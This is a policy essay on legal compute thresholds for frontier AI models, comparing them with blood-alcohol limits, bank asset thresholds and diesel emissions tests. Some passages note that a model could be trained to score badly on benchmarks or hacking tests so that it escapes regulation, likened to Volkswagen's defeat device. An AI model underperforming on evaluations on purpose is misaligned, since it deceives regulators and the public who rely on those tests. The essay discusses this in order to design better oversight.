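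Anthropic's second condition partly answers Sacks's worry about small companies. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $100 million and spends $200 million on research would have no duties under the framework. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the leaked draft, 陈 (2026) estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both conditions. But Sacks was worried about what would happen "eventually", and Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold only for inflation. If the AI market keeps growing faster than prices, more companies will pass that threshold each year. 陈 also thinks the rules would cost established companies least and make entry very expensive for newcomers.

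Because of the money condition, the framework would miss a dangerous model built by a small, efficient laboratory. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a company can afford one while spending far less than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic has accepted missing some models to spare small developers. That may be sensible, but it limits the domain by wealth, and a model's ability to help with a biological attack doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

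Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, and recommends reviewing the conditions at least once a year. The leaked bill seems less flexible. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it "remarkably rigid" because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. If Congress also had to change the compute threshold, 10^25 would have to remain valid for far longer than the margin table suggests it can.

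### Compute first, tests second

Sacks's complaint about cost applies more strongly to the duties Anthropic proposes than to its threshold. Regular risk reports and outside evaluations are demanding requirements for a developer whose model has only crossed a crude threshold. In 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom of California had questioned the whole idea of compute thresholds, the newsletter Transformer defended a cheaper arrangement in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. Developers would have to test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would restrict a model only on the results of those tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis, similarly treats a threshold as a means rather than an end, and recommends pairing it with a mechanism for updating it.

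The main reason to use compute rather than test every model is that testing is expensive. A serious capability test can be a large experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, so that testers can measure how much the model helps. Transformer argues that requiring such tests of every new model would be ruinous for start-ups and would mostly examine models that nobody has reason to fear.

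Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and that a full test costs $1 million per model. A compute threshold picks out 50 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Testing those 50 costs $50 million and testing all 1,000 costs $1 billion, so finding the tenth dangerous model costs an extra $950 million. Filtering by compute is clearly the better choice if missing that model would do $50 million of harm on average, but testing every model is much better if the harm would be $5 billion.

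The case for the filter weakens as the threshold misses more models. In 2024, Transformer wrote that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. After GPT-5 and Anthropic's disclosure, that is no longer a safe assumption. Transformer also suggested raising the threshold whenever a new generation of models turned out to be harmless. That works while developers keep the same methods. If the methods change, a regulator can't use a test passed at 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to predict what 10^26 FLOP will produce in 2028.

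A rule could catch some of the capable models that fall below the compute threshold by requiring full tests of any model that scores as well on standard benchmarks as the models above it. Screening models this way would take little extra work, because developers already run these benchmarks on almost everything they release. Transformer reports that versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024, had a clause of this kind, and calls it a bit of a fudge. A developer could train a model to do badly on the benchmarks, but a company that wants customers has a strong reason to do well on them.

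Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by a company that develops language models, warns that compute thresholds could divert attention from harms that AI already causes. Cohere contrasts compute with low birth weight, which doctors have clear evidence linking to harm. The contrast is fair, but a low birth weight is a reason to look more closely at a baby, and many small babies turn out to be healthy. Doctors accept the needless checks because they do little harm compared with a missed illness.

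Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability works whether or not compute tracks capability, because a court looks at harm that has already happened. But it is much less useful against a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Amodei wants regulation "in addition to" liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Europe will soon have both, because its strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

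Capability tests can also be wrong, since a dangerous model can pass a test that allows the agent too few tokens. Testers also have to wait for a model to exist, so compute is most useful for helping a regulator decide which tests to prepare for.

### Trusting a pattern without knowing its cause

Every number in the margin table depends on a growth rate that researchers estimated from past data. A critic can fairly object that nobody can know how long a regularity will last without knowing why it holds. In 1912, Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken had excellent evidence that it would be fed again, but it did not know why its owner was feeding it.

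The objection applies to more than compute thresholds. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases a much broader policy argument on scaling laws supported by over a decade of evidence. That is a good record, but the chicken was also fed reliably until the day it was killed. Setting a period in the statute doesn't answer the critic either, because choosing two years rather than ten presupposes some knowledge of what could go wrong and how fast.

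One reply is that we do partly know why scaling laws hold. On a common account, the reason lies mostly in the data. Text contains patterns of very unequal importance. Common words and basic grammar help a great deal in guessing the next fragment, and a long tail of rarer patterns each help a little. A model learns the important ones first, and a larger training run gets further down the tail. Suppose that learning the *k*-th most important pattern removes an amount of error proportional to *k*^−(1+*a*), where *a* is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first *n* patterns still has an error of about

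$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

The remaining error is a power law in *n*. If *n* grows as a power of compute, the error is also a power law in compute, as in a scaling law.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, 2020) predicts that error falls as the number of parameters raised to the power −4/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If *d* were 40, a model ten times as large would have about a fifth less error. The paper tests the prediction on artificial tasks with adjustable *d*, image classifiers and language models. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully, 2022) analyses a simplified learner mathematically and finds that the power law in its error comes from a power law in the data. The improvement levels off where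 the power law in the data ends.

This helps explain why the curves kept their general shape when developers changed architectures, since a new architecture mostly changes the constants. It also suggests when the curves might stop holding, for instance when developers run out of fresh text and their models start memorizing what they have already seen.

But the explanation covers only the step from compute to prediction error within one recipe, which was already the most secure part of the link. It doesn't cover how prediction error relates to the ability to break into a computer network, or what happens when a model learns by attempting tasks instead of reading text. Above all, it doesn't predict *g*, because efficiency growth depends on researchers' ideas, and no theory about the structure of text can forecast how many good ones they will have next year. There is also more than one way to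 derive a power law, so a good fit is only modest evidence for any particular derivation.

### Noticing in time

The other reply is that people can rely on something they don't understand if they notice quickly when it stops working. Doctors had used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. But human bodies stayed much the same over that time, while AI developers change their methods all the time. Monitoring can make up for that only if regulators can detect a failure and change the rule before the margin runs out. With a tenfold margin and sixfold growth, they have eight months before the more efficient developer gets under the threshold. A yearly review can easily use up all of that before anyone has drafted an amendment.

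Regulators who test only models above the threshold also can't detect dangerous ones below it. They need to sample those models too, but a random sample gives weak evidence. Suppose they test 100 of 1,000 models at random and find nothing dangerous. At the 95% confidence level, they can conclude only that fewer than about 3% are dangerous, so they could have missed nearly 30. They would do better to choose models that are just under the threshold, do surprisingly well on public benchmarks, or learned from a much stronger model.

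If regulators wait for a dangerous model to appear below the threshold, the rule will already have failed. They could get an earlier warning by tracking the least compute with which anyone has reached some lesser skill, such as solving a fixed set of moderately hard hacking exercises. If that figure fell eightfold in a year instead of sixfold, regulators would learn that a tenfold margin lasts 1.1 years rather than 1.3 while they could still act on it. For a rule aimed at leaders, they could track how often the model with more compute is the stronger of two from the same year. That share was over 90% in the small 2025 sample, and lawmakers might order a review if it fell below, say, 80%. Choosing the cutoff before the results come in matters more than its exact value.

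Regulators would need information that developers keep confidential. Anthropic has volunteered some of it, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is how a company divides its compute. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, one of the factors most likely to change *g*. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could see the unredacted figures, but it might be no surer than METR what they meant, and a legislature would have to rely on the regulator's account of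 them.

Monitoring is still the better response, because it covers the whole link between compute and capability, not just the part that theory explains. How far officials should trust it depends on how much harm a missed model could do. If missing a model would only delay a report, they can correct the threshold afterwards. If it could lead to an epidemic, they also need a wide margin and tests below the threshold, because they might not learn that the threshold had failed until the harm occurred.

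Lawmakers can also decide what happens to a compute threshold when nobody acts. At present it stays the same until an agency or a legislature changes it, so a rule with an absolute aim misses more models every year. A statute could instead lower the threshold automatically unless the agency finds that efficiency has grown more slowly than expected. Delay would then mean covering some models needlessly, which is usually the less harmful mistake when the danger is catastrophic. Developers who thought the new threshold was too low would also have a reason to publish their own compute data.

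## Three older legal proxies compared

Legislatures relied on imperfect proxies long before they regulated training compute. Blood alcohol stands in for dangerous driving, a bank's assets for the damage its failure would do, and a car's laboratory emissions for its emissions on the road. None of these links is a law of nature, so the lawlike standard would rule out all three. The bounded-reliability standard gives a different answer for each. None of the work cited below on drivers, banks and cars compares them with AI models, so the parallels with compute are only analogies.

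### Blood alcohol limits

Many countries once punished drivers only for being drunk in charge of a vehicle. That law was hard to enforce and missed many people whose driving was impaired. Scandinavian countries instead set a limit on the alcohol in a driver's blood. But *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* (Allsop, 2020) explains that there was little direct evidence on whether moderate amounts of alcohol caused collisions.

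That evidence came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, where an Indiana University team studied a year of road accidents in 1962–63. *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) describes the design. The researchers interviewed and breath-tested most of the drivers in that year's accidents. For comparison, they stopped other drivers at random at the places and times of accidents from earlier years. Drivers with at least 0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood had significantly more accidents than drivers with almost none. Within a few years, North America and much of Europe had adopted blood-alcohol limits, many of them 0.8 or 1.0 grams per litre.

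Two later American studies compared drivers who had crashed with more closely matched drivers who had not. Blomberg, Peck and colleagues (2005), in *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, covered 2,871 crashes in California and Florida. For each driver in a crash, they tested two others who passed the same spot at the same time a week later. Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, used the same method in Virginia Beach, with more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed and 6,000 who had not. The table shows both studies' estimates for all crashes beside Allsop's for fatal ones, each as a multiple of a sober driver's risk.

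| Blood alcohol (g/L) | Any crash (Lacey and colleagues) | Fatal collision (Allsop) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | About 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | About 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | About 10 |

The link between alcohol and crashing is stable in Mitchell's sense, but it is not strong. In Virginia Beach, 95% of the drivers who crashed had no alcohol in their breath, and only 95 out of 3,353 were at or above the American limit of 0.8. Using the limit to predict who will crash would miss almost everybody. But the limit is meant to keep drunk people from driving, and it is enough for that purpose that drivers at or above it made up 2.8% of those who crashed and 0.4% of the others.

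People also differ in how alcohol affects them. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash at about 0.9 g/L was 11 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 and over, and 52 times for males aged 16 to 20. A single limit can still serve both groups, because even the less affected drivers are far more dangerous than sober ones. Many European countries also set a lower limit for new drivers.

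Differences between people can hide the effect of alcohol. In both Grand Rapids and Virginia Beach, drivers with very little alcohol in their blood seemed safer than sober ones. Allsop found a likely reason in the Grand Rapids data: frequent drinkers had fewer accidents than people who rarely drank. Suppose frequent drinkers have 10 accidents per million trips when sober and 12 after one drink, while other drivers have 20 and 26. If frequent drinkers make 30% of the sober trips and 90% of the trips after one drink, the overall rates are 17 when sober and 13.4 after one drink. One drink seems to make driving safer, although it raises the risk in both groups. In the same way, a small developer with a better recipe can make extra compute look useless.

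The link between alcohol and crashes has survived decades of enforcement. Drivers can stay under the limit only by drinking less or waiting, and both make them safer. The link depends mainly on human physiology, which changes far more slowly than any statute. The exact risk multiples are less constant. In the Grand Rapids study the risk had nearly doubled by 0.8 to 1.0 g/L, whereas in Virginia Beach it had quadrupled at 0.8. But a fixed limit needs little more than a steep rise in risk at high levels, which all three studies found.

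Lawmakers set many of the first limits too high. Allsop estimates that in England and Wales, where the limit is 0.8, for every four deaths in collisions involving a driver over the limit, there is one in a collision involving a driver who had been drinking but was under it. Lawmakers responded by lowering the limits, and by 2012 most countries in the European Union had a limit of 0.5. AAAM (2016), an association for automotive medicine, reports that when American states went from 1.0 to 0.8, alcohol-related crashes, deaths or injuries fell by 5 to 16%. These corrections took decades, and people presumably died because of the delay, but the old limits didn't become less accurate in the meantime.

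### Bank size

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied those rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks with more than $100 billion. The Fed set out how it would use that power in its 2019 "tailoring rule".

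Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. According to the law firm Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, its business was concentrated on start-ups and it relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Owners of such deposits have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also done too little to prepare for changes in interest rates, and supervisors had not kept up with its rapid growth. A bank's total assets do not measure any of these weaknesses.

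A bank's size is a better guide to how much harm its failure would do than to how likely it is to fail, but for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) it was a poor guide to the harm too. The Fed's own review, quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*, found that the trouble that spread to other banks had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework".

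People still disagree about whether the higher threshold caused the bank's failure. Announcing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's managers, then its own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and doing too little about those they found. KQED reported that the Fed's review also blamed the 2019 changes and a shift towards less assertive supervision. The 2019 changes had reduced the capital (a cushion against losses) and liquidity (cash and easily sold assets) that the bank had to hold. Stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

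Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Fed and voted for the 2019 changes, told an interviewer in March 2026 that Silicon Valley Bank's collapse was "really a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* instead points to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. In a June 2026 letter to Bowman, senators replied that several government reviews had named the 2019 deregulation as a key contributor (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

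The best evidence for blaming supervision is that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. Officials already knew of many problems, so they didn't need a lower line to draw their attention to the bank. But the line affected how much capital and liquidity the bank had to hold, and the review's cautious wording on that point seems about right. The higher line probably weakened the bank but wasn't enough to explain its failure. A single case can't show what would have happened under the old rules. In 2026 the Fed commissioned an outside review of the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as quick, limited in scope and done by the Fed's own staff.

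The background conditions include the value of the dollar, the size of the economy, the kinds of business banks do and how quickly depositors can withdraw their money. The first two change slowly and predictably, so lawmakers can correct for them by indexing the threshold. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to do this, and the Fed is considering adjusting thresholds in its own rules every five years, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes). If the dollar value of the economy grew 5% a year, a threshold would need to rise by about 28% after five years to keep pace.

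Indexing the asset threshold would not have brought Silicon Valley Bank under the tougher standards, because it would have raised the threshold further above the bank's size. Indexing corrects for changes in what a dollar of assets means, but not for anything that size doesn't measure. Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that the Fed also plans to let banks grow larger before its tougher standards apply. Officials who blame supervision for the bank's failure have little reason to lower the threshold, so a failure just below it has not led to a lower one.

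Silicon Valley Bank's failure is also weak evidence on whether size still predicts danger once a rule is based on it, because the bank was growing quickly rather than holding itself below a threshold. A bank that does stay small to avoid the rules will usually do less damage if it fails, much as a driver who drinks less is safer.

### Diesel emissions tests

Carmakers in the European Union have to submit a prototype of each new model for approval before they can sell it. For many years the emissions test took place entirely in a laboratory. It lasted 20 minutes, covered the equivalent of 11 kilometres and averaged 34 kilometres an hour.

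*The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) gives the limits for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs, as 180 milligrams per kilometre for new diesel cars from 2011 and 80 from 2015. On the road, cars built to the first limit emitted about 800 on average, and cars built to the second about 450. The newer cars were cleaner, so the tests supported the right ranking, but an official who took the legal limit as a measure of actual emissions would have underestimated those of the newer cars by a factor of more than five.

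Part of the gap came from differences between the test and ordinary driving. Manufacturers also used the freedom the procedure left them, for example over tyre pressure, brake adjustment and whether the alternator was running. Some broke the law. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device" in 11 million vehicles worldwide. Its software turned the emissions controls on when it detected a laboratory test and turned them off again on the road.

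Carbon dioxide figures from the same auditors allow a rough test of Goodhart's law. In 2009 the EU introduced binding targets for each carmaker's average emissions, and measured compliance in the laboratory. The road figures below are estimates that use fuel consumption data drivers record on the website Spritmonitor.de.

| Year | Laboratory (g/km) | Road (g/km) | Gap (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 12 |
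| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 26 |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 47 |

The gap grew by 14 grams in the eight years before the law set targets for the laboratory figure and by 21 grams in the seven years after, or about 70% faster per year. This fits Goodhart's law, although the gap was already growing and other things changed over the same period. The official figure fell by almost a third between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%. In 2024 the auditors found that most cars on European roads emitted as much carbon dioxide as they had 12 years earlier (Van Overstraeten, 2024, *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen*).

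The chemistry of a diesel engine is about as close to a law of nature as a regulator could hope for. The same engine, running the same way on the same fuel, will produce about the same gases on a road in Stuttgart as in a laboratory. The laboratory test still failed as a proxy for emissions on the road, because it depended on cars running the same way in both places, and manufacturers could change that with a software update. Even a regularity that meets the lawlike standard is therefore not enough to make a rule reliable.

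European officials were slow to act on clear signs that the test was failing. The European Commission's research centre reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2011, and a working group chose on-road testing in 2012. But American regulators were the ones who exposed Volkswagen in September 2015, and Europe did not require all new cars to pass a road test until September 2019.

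Regulators changed the measurement, because a lower laboratory limit would have left the gap in place. Testers now attach portable equipment to a car and drive it in normal traffic. The first road limit for diesels was 168 milligrams, more than twice the laboratory limit, but it still had an effect. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car sold in Germany had met it, many of them because of better exhaust-cleaning equipment. Manufacturers also recalled more than ten million older cars for repair, but the limited data suggest that emissions hardly fell.

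Road tests still exclude temperatures below minus 7°C and aggressive driving, so a manufacturer could design a car to be clean only within the tested conditions. When the EU changed its laboratory test for carbon dioxide, manufacturers gained an incentive to report high rather than low emissions, because later targets were to be percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline and a higher baseline would make them easier to meet. Across 114 vehicles, manufacturers declared emissions that were on average about 4.5% higher than those measured in the test.

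### Where compute resembles them, and where it doesn't

Compute thresholds and alcohol limits both rely on a causal link that varies from case to case. More alcohol makes a given driver more dangerous, and more compute makes a given training recipe produce a more capable model. But the variation matters much more for AI. In the estimates for 2025, GPT-5 slightly outperformed a model trained with about eight times as much compute, so differences between developers can outweigh differences in compute. A sober driver, by contrast, is almost always safer than the same driver at 0.8 g/L, and usually safer than anyone else at that level.

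Compute is also an input, like the number of glasses someone has drunk, whereas a breath test measures the alcohol that has reached the blood. Allsop mentions that the strength of familiar drinks changes, so drivers have to keep reassessing how much they can have. Regulators likewise have to reassess a compute threshold as algorithms become more efficient. If drinks became six times as strong every year, a limit of two glasses would have to fall to a third of a glass after one year to keep drivers equally sober. Police would stop counting glasses and rely on breath tests, but an AI regulator can't quite do the same, because the nearest equivalent, a capability test, can only be run once the model exists.

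The bank threshold is probably the closest match. Assets and compute are both measures of size that outsiders can check, but neither captures how an organization uses what it has. Silicon Valley Bank's dependence on start-ups and uninsured deposits didn't affect whether it met the asset threshold, just as distillation or unusually good training data doesn't affect a model's operation count. Even if a legislature updates either threshold perfectly, it can still miss a dangerous bank or model.

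A compute threshold goes out of date much faster than a bank threshold, though. If the Fed adjusted its bank threshold every five years, as it is considering, 5% annual growth would leave the threshold 28% out of date by the time of each adjustment. With sixfold annual growth in efficiency, a compute threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would be wrong by a factor of almost 8,000 after five years. Bank supervisors also examine banks below the threshold, which is how they had 31 open findings about Silicon Valley Bank. Under a compute rule, officials may never have looked at a model that the threshold misses.

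Europe's power to designate a model below the compute threshold is only a partial remedy, because officials must recognize the exception and be willing to act. Congress had left the Fed free to apply stricter rules to banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, and the Fed chose lighter ones. After an accident with a model below the threshold, European officials would probably argue about the threshold and the supervision, as American officials have since 2023. The fourth question of the bounded-reliability standard requires agreement in advance on how many missed models are too many, which would give them a firmer basis for that argument.

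In both the diesel case and compute regulation, the regulated companies employ skilled engineers who know far more than the regulator. Drivers can't see nitrogen oxides, so carmakers lost no customers by selling cars that polluted on the road, whereas an AI developer has an incentive not to train a weaker model to stay below a threshold, because it would lose customers. But the developer can escape the rule without a defeat device, because finding a more efficient method is legal.

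The warning from diesel cars applies even more to the capability tests that a compute threshold triggers. Like the old laboratory test, they measure something close to the harm, but under conditions that differ from ordinary use. A model could do badly on a test of hacking skills and still hack well when a patient attacker uses it, either because its developer arranged the low score or because the testers allowed too few tokens. The equivalent of the European remedy would be to test models after release, under the conditions in which people use them, and to vary those conditions so that developers can't prepare for one fixed test.

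Like the carmakers that inflated their carbon dioxide figures, AI companies could gain from overstating their compute if a threshold depends on the largest training run. If lawmakers set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, the company with that run could double the threshold for every other model, including its own smaller ones, by doubling its reported compute. It would still have to report its largest model, but it might free several others from the rule. Such a threshold therefore requires audited compute figures, and the auditors should look for exaggeration as well as concealment.
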